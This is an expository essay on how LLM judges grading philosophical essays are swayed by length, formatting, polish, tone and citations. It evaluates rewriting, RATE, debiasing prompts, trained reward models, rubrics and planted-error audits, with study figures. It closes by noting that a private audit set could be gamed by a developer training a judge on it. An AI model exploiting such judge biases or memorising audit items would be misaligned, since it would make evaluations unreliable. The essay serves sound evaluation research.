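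Word limits can over-correct too. At 300 words, two systems may each have room for one objection to utilitarianism and do equally well. At 1,500 words, one may anticipate the best replies and answer them, while the other repeats itself. An evaluator who used only the short limit would miss this difference. Setting the same question at both lengths would reveal it and also show whether a system can decide what to leave out.

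Regression is still useful for essays that already exist, provided there are enough of them and neither system always writes the longer one. An evaluator can then report the win rate with and without the length term, which in the earlier example would be 69% and 55%. If the estimated effect of length is accurate and reflects both bias and merit, the fair win rate lies between the two. A system that leads on both figures probably doesn't owe its lead to length bias. If it leads only before the correction, someone has to read the longer essays and check whether the extra words improve the argument.

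## Do rewriting, rubrics and planted errors make judges attend to the argument?

Rewriting and rubrics can both help judges attend to the argument, but each can also introduce errors. A rewriter may repair a bad argument while removing its polish, and a judge using a rubric that leaves little room for style may reward an essay for mentioning many points rather than arguing well for one. Planting errors lets an evaluator test whether a judge responds to the argument, but it doesn't correct the judge's marks.

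Of these controls, only rubrics have been tested on a large scale in philosophy, using moral dilemmas. The evidence for the others comes from factual questions, chat answers, film reviews and mathematics, so applying it to philosophical essays is extrapolation.

### Giving every text the same style

An evaluator can convert every text into one style and show the judge only the converted versions. The lightest conversion removes headings, bullet points and bold type. A simple program can do this, and it is worth doing because most of the judges in *Judging the Judges* had a stronger preference for markdown than for length. In a heavier conversion, a language model paraphrases each text in plain prose or reduces it to numbered premises and a conclusion. This removes more of the style, but the model has to interpret the argument.

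Suppose an author writes:

> If physicalism is false, zombies are possible. Zombies are possible. So physicalism is false.

Suppose an author argues that if physicalism is false, zombies are possible, and that zombies are possible, so physicalism is false. This is invalid, just as it is invalid to argue that if it has rained the street is wet, and the street is wet, so it has rained. A street cleaner may have just passed. Swapping the two halves of the first premise gives the familiar valid argument, in which the possibility of zombies implies that physicalism is false. A language model that rewrites the text may therefore give the judge a better argument than the author made. If it was trained on many copies of the valid version, it may swap the two halves while tidying the prose. Or it may write that the possibility of zombies "is what we would expect if physicalism were false", which turns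 a failed proof into a modest piece of evidence.

A rewriter can also damage a good argument. If an evaluator tells it to remove hedges, it may delete "only if conceivability entails possibility" from the essay discussed earlier, and the author will then seem to claim to have refuted physicalism outright.

Rewriting can only help if style caused the judge's mistakes. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 72 answers by secondary-school students that an LLM judge had misgraded by at least two points, and put them into a standard format. The judge still misgraded 64 of them by at least two points, so the students' untidy presentation was apparently not the main problem. Even the small improvement may be partly luck, because a judge that regrades its worst cases will usually get a few of them right by chance.

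Rewriting worked much better when presentation was the problem. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) compared pairs of answers that reached the same correct conclusion. In each pair, one answer was plain and complete, while the other displayed its sources but left out or weakened a necessary step. Two people independently preferred the plain answer in 91 of 100 pairs. A model then removed the display of sources and recorded each answer's conclusion, reasoning and omissions, and a second model call compared the two records. This procedure chose the more complete answer in 96.5 to 100% of comparisons.

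The procedure needs two model calls instead of one, and the first does part of the judging because it has to identify what an answer omits. A missing step in a chain of facts is also easier to notice than a missing premise in an essay on free will. Zhao and colleagues did not test philosophical texts, and an evaluator using their method on essays would need philosophers to compare at least a sample of the records with the originals.

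### Rewriting twice

RATE, the double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues, corrects for some of the rewriter's unintended changes. It estimates how much, on average across many texts, a judge's marks depend on a feature such as length or polish, but it doesn't give a corrected mark for any one essay.

Suppose a judge gives a roughly written critique a mark of 60. A language model polishes it but also adds a missing premise, and the mark rises to 70. Comparing these two versions would put the effect of polish at 10 points. Under RATE, the model then makes the polished version rough again. If the premise stays in and the new rough version gets 66, the estimated effect of polish is 70 − 66 = 4 points. The other 6 points came from the premise, which is in both of the versions RATE compares.

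In general, let y be a text without the feature, y₁ a rewrite that adds it, and y₂ a rewrite of y₁ that removes it again. The estimate for that text is

R(y₁) − R(y₂),

where R is the mark. For a text that has the feature to begin with, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it, so the subtraction runs the other way.

In the earlier example of film reviews, the true effect of beginning with a vowel was about zero, because only the typing errors should have affected the score. As the researchers added more errors, the estimates from a plain comparison and from single rewrites moved away from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it. RATE's estimate also stayed near zero for the effect of length on a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative, even when the researchers had selected reviews so that length and praise were correlated.

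RATE is guaranteed to work only under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and those changes must affect the mark by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Rewrites of philosophical text could easily violate the first assumption. If the model drops the new premise when it makes the critique rough again, the mark returns to 60 and the estimate to 10. Similarly, a model asked to expand a short essay may add a good reply to an objection instead of padding, and the estimated effect of length would then include the value of that reply.

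Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60 in 2024. Essays are longer, but paying philosophers to check whether the rewrites changed the arguments would probably cost far more than the rewriting. Nobody seems to have used RATE on philosophical text.

### Telling the judge what to ignore

Changing the judge's instructions takes less work than changing the texts. *Judging the Judges* compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt, scoring with a general rubric, reasoning step by step, showing each pair in both orders and taking a majority vote. The strongest strategy on ordinary chat questions had the judge reason step by step and fill in the rubric, then do the same with the answers in the opposite order. If the two verdicts differed, the result was a tie.

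The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched human verdicts. LLMBar is a set of questions, each with one clearly better answer and one that is superficially appealing.

| Judge | MT-Bench: plain prompt | MT-Bench: step by step | MT-Bench: combination | LLMBar: plain prompt | LLMBar: step by step | LLMBar: combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
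| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |

With 20 comparisons on MT-Bench, about one would look significant by chance even if no strategy worked. After correction for multiple comparisons, two gains remained significant, both from the combination: 11.5 percentage points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper's abstract includes a third, Claude's gain from step-by-step reasoning alone, but it is significant after correction on only one of the paper's two statistical tests.

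The combination did worse than the plain prompt on LLMBar for three of the five judges. If a judge changed its verdict when the answers were swapped, the rule recorded a tie, which is always wrong when one answer is clearly better. Step-by-step reasoning alone didn't have this drawback.

A strategy could improve agreement with people without reducing bias towards style. Claude's preference for markdown rose from +0.68 with the plain prompt to +0.73 with the combination, although step-by-step reasoning alone reduced it to +0.49. No strategy reduced length bias in every judge. The combination takes two calls per comparison, which together cost about $0.001 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about $0.015 with Claude.

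*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two strategies that, unlike those above, named the bias. The first warned the judge about a particular bias before it chose between two answers. The second had the judge choose, review its choice for signs of the bias, and then decide again. For the test of tone, another model rewrote wrong answers to factual questions in definite language and right answers in hesitant language. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

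| Judge | Length test: no warning | Length test: warning | Length test: self-review | Tone test: no warning | Tone test: warning | Tone test: self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |

A warning did little to reduce length bias, while self-review helped Gemma a great deal. With fabricated citations, the warning helped Gemma more than self-review did. Gemma chose the right answer 51.0% of the time without help, 65.6% with self-review and 74.8% with a warning. When Claude reviewed its mistakes on this test, it often identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still rated its choice as unbiased.

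In the test of tone, the hesitant answer was always the right one, so a judge that always preferred hesitation would have scored 100%. Part of the improvement could come from judges penalising confidence, which would be unfair to a philosopher who has good reason to be sure. The judges could also use their own knowledge of the facts, which they can't do to settle a question such as whether free will exists. Yin and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that their results carry over to subjective tasks. A warning adds only a few words to the prompt, while self-review requires further calls to the model.

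Warnings can also make a judge miss differences it should notice. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 had chosen the answer with citations 85.8% of the time when both answers had the same content. Strict instructions suppressed this preference, and the judges still chose a correct answer over an incorrect one at least 93% of the time. But when both answers were correct and one had better reasoning, the judges called a tie more often.

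This is a serious drawback for philosophy. When two essays on personal identity are compared, one often leaves out a step that the other supplies, but rarely is one simply right and the other wrong. A judge that applies "ignore presentation" too broadly may dismiss the extra step as presentation. An evaluator who tested the instruction only on blatant errors would not detect this.

Another option is to let the judge model reason before it answers. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) padded the worse answer in each pair and measured how consistently Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, still judged correctly. Reasoning raised its score from 73.9 to 83.5 but took roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computing. The study used only answers that could be checked. On philosophical critiques, Cooper and colleagues found that built-in reasoning helped some judges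 and hurt others.

### Training a judge to resist style

Developers can instead train a reward model on examples that teach it to ignore a cue. NCSOFT built one to correct several biases in an earlier model, including length bias. When Reber and colleagues compared the two models with RATE, the newer one had improved less than a plain comparison suggested, and it may have started to penalise complexity. Such a model could give a philosophical text a lower score for drawing a necessary distinction.

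General training doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases and found that even strong ones, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2, were highly susceptible to several.

Training against one cue may not help with another. Yin and colleagues tested a small model that other researchers had trained to spot four kinds of bias in a judge's verdicts, including length bias. Its feedback raised Gemma's accuracy on the length test from 76.4% to 89.4%. But on three kinds of bias the model had not been trained to spot, its feedback made the judges less accurate in five of nine cases, including all three tests of formatting.

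The closest example from philosophy is a judge that researchers trained on experts' marks for philosophical critiques. Its marks hardly changed when the wording did, but that was already true before the training. The training also required hundreds of expert ratings.

### What a rubric rewards instead

A judge asked to grade an essay overall can let polish influence the whole grade. A specific criterion leaves less room for this. If the criterion is whether an essay on the footbridge case answers the objection that our intuitions about pushing people are unreliable, an elegant essay that never mentions the objection gets no credit. People can also apply such criteria fairly consistently. In *MoReBench*, two experts separately decided which criteria some of the answers met, and their agreement was 0.75 (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

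General criteria have less effect. Judges using the rubric in *Judging the Judges* scored accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. On its own, the rubric changed their agreement with people on MT-Bench by −1.0 to +2.2 percentage points. A judge with a length bias can still favor longer answers when scoring completeness, and one that likes polish can favor polished answers when scoring clarity. Jayarao and colleagues wrote separate rubrics for different kinds of question, which raised Qwen 3 4B's accuracy on safety questions from 84% to 95%, using about a quarter more computing. Safety questions suit a rubric because their standards can be written down in advance. On difficult chat questions, the rubrics helped less than reasoning did.

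Specific criteria have two faults of their own, and *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) provides evidence of both. The paper re-examines the 500 public dilemmas in *MoReBench*, for which philosophers had written the criteria.

A rubric can be faulty because its criteria require particular phrasing. In one dilemma, a student wants to take a German shepherd to college. A criterion written by a person called for an answer that "honestly assesses" whether a small dormitory room is "suitable and humane" for a large, active dog. GPT-5.4's answer failed this criterion but met a similar one, written by a model, about the dog's welfare and whether campus life suited the dog. Across 5,181 such pairs of criteria, answers met the human version 81.4% of the time and the model's version 89.4%.

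Zhu and Lazar then had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 human criteria against MoReBench's own instruction that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 proposed new wording for those that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted or replaced it. The two models changed 44% of the criteria. This raised the mean score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3 for the same answers.

This is good evidence that a score of 71 on this benchmark doesn't mean a model's moral reasoning is 71% of the way to an expert's. Some criteria were too narrow. One rewarded an answer only if it said that refusing medication would leave the therapist with an unclear path forward, which a good answer could easily omit. Its replacement covers the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on future care.

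It is much weaker evidence that the models reason well, because easier criteria raise the scores of bad answers too. A stock sentence about "implications for your future care" might meet the new criterion without any thought about the patient. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that, without human answers to the dilemmas for comparison, the scores can't show whether the models are better or worse than people.

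The new criteria also narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 11.7 points to 7.6, and Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, came within about a point of Claude Opus 4.6. The order of the models changed only moderately (ρ = 0.85, calculated from the published scores). The share of human criteria judged to fail the requirement also depended on which model checked them. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, it was 48% with GPT-5.4 and 30% with Kimi K2.5.

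Experts wrote weak, middling and strong pieces of moral reasoning to test MoReBench, and scoring these pieces under both the old and new criteria could help show what the revision did. If the weak pieces gained as much as the strong ones, the revision would mainly have made the benchmark easier. If only the strong pieces gained, the old criteria had been penalising good reasoning.

The other fault is that criteria reward coverage. Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write lists of criteria for 100 dilemmas, and checked how much of the human rubrics these lists covered. Llama 3.1 8B's lists covered 86.2%, although its analyses of the same dilemmas scored only 53.5 against the human rubrics. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the judge checked the lists only for the same moral points. But they show that a text can match most of a rubric without containing any argument.

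An essay that gives one sentence to each of ten considerations may therefore beat one that shows why a single consideration is decisive. An evaluator could add a criterion such as "explains why this consideration outweighs the others", but applying it would require more discretion, which could let style influence the mark again. Zhu and Lazar accept that rubrics like these don't test whether an argument is logically valid. They didn't reword any answers either, so the effect of polish on the scores is unknown. Writing the criteria also takes a lot of expert time, because each new question needs its own list.

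### Planting an error

None of these controls guarantees that the judge will notice a bad argument. An evaluator can test this directly by writing an argument, planting an error in a copy, and preparing a plain and a polished version of each. Suppose a judge gives these marks, averaged over many arguments:

| | Plain | Polished | Effect of polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | 70 | 76 | +6 |
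| Flawed argument | 50 | 66 | +16 |
| Gap between sound and flawed | 20 | 10 | |

The marks are invented. "Sound" means only that the reasoning contains no planted error, so a grader need not accept the conclusion. Polish raises the sound argument's mark by 6 points and the flawed argument's by 16, which cuts the gap between them from 20 points to 10. If it had added 6 points to each, the gap would still be 20. An evaluator who tested polish only on sound arguments would find the 6-point rise but miss the shrinking gap.

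The smaller gap matters because judges' marks vary. Suppose each mark also has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The chance of ranking the sound argument higher is

Φ(gap / (5√2)),

which is 99.8% when both texts are plain and 92% when both are polished. If the sound argument is plain and the flawed one polished, the gap is only 4 points and the chance is 71%.

Polish might be hiding the error, but some judges also mark good texts within a narrow range, so a text that starts at 50 has more room to rise than one that starts at 70. The evaluator can check by adding an argument with no errors that is too minor to deserve more than 50. If polish also raises its mark by 16 points, the judge is compressing its marks rather than missing the error.

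The four versions must differ only in polish and in whether they contain the planted error. A language model asked to polish the invalid zombie argument may also remove the fallacy. It is safer to polish the sound version first and then have a person plant the same error in both the plain and the polished text, changing as few words as possible. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes a similar precaution for short factual answers. A model writes two responses in the same style that are identical except for the answer, which it encloses in tags so that a checker can compare the rest. In an essay, the tags could enclose the faulty step, although later paragraphs that rely on it may also need small changes.

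Philosophers who don't know which texts contain planted errors should then look for the errors. If they can't find one, it may be too subtle for a fair test. If they find an equally bad error in the "sound" version, the evaluator should replace that argument.

The errors should also vary in severity. In Zhao and colleagues' study, strict instructions made judges miss moderate differences in reasoning, even though they could still tell right answers from wrong ones. A philosophy audit could include an invalid inference, a shift in the meaning of "free", an objection to something the author never claimed, and a premise that needs support but has none.

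The sound versions also help to identify a judge that finds fault with every argument. When Mao and colleagues told their judge to verify each answer before marking it, the share of marks that were wrong by at least two points rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. An instruction to look for errors could similarly lower the marks of good philosophical arguments, but in a test that used only flawed ones, the harsher marking would look like an improvement.

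### Adding length, tone and nonsense

The same design works for other cues. Padding Bob's objection to utilitarianism tests whether length affects the judge's marks, and adding "clearly" before "suggests" tests whether tone does. Every combination of sound or flawed, plain or polished, short or long, and neutral or assertive gives 16 versions of each argument, so the judge would have to mark 800 texts for 50 arguments.

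A smaller audit changes one cue at a time. The sound and flawed versions of each argument each appear in four forms: basic, more polished, longer, and more confident. That makes eight texts per argument, or 400 in total. This design could miss effects that appear only when cues are combined, such as a judge overlooking an error only when the text is both long and polished.

Another version should replace the padding with a good reply to an objection. If the judge doesn't give this version a higher score, it may be unaffected by padding only because it ignores everything after the first few paragraphs.

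As a last check, an evaluator could include a paragraph of fluent nonsense, with sentences such as "Freedom is the horizon on which the will becomes present to its own absence", which sounds philosophical but makes no clear claim. The judge should give this paragraph close to the lowest mark. Herrera-Berg and colleagues found that older models overrated such sentences. The audit should also include a difficult but meaningful passage, perhaps from Kant, because a judge could pass the nonsense test by marking down all abstract prose.

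Another kind of nonsense is easy to produce by shuffling the sentences of a good essay. This keeps the essay's length, vocabulary and most of its polish, but destroys the order of the reasoning. If a judge marks the shuffled version almost as highly as the original, the judge is probably responding to the topic and the wording.

Researchers have planted errors in mathematical proofs and factual answers, but nobody seems to have published a similar audit for philosophical essays. Having a judge mark even 800 texts at two cents each would cost only $16. Most of the expense would be in writing and checking the arguments. If each flawed argument took a philosopher half an hour to write and two others a quarter of an hour each to check, 50 arguments would take 50 hours. The evaluator would also have to keep the set private, because a developer who had seen it could train a judge to recognise those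 particular errors.
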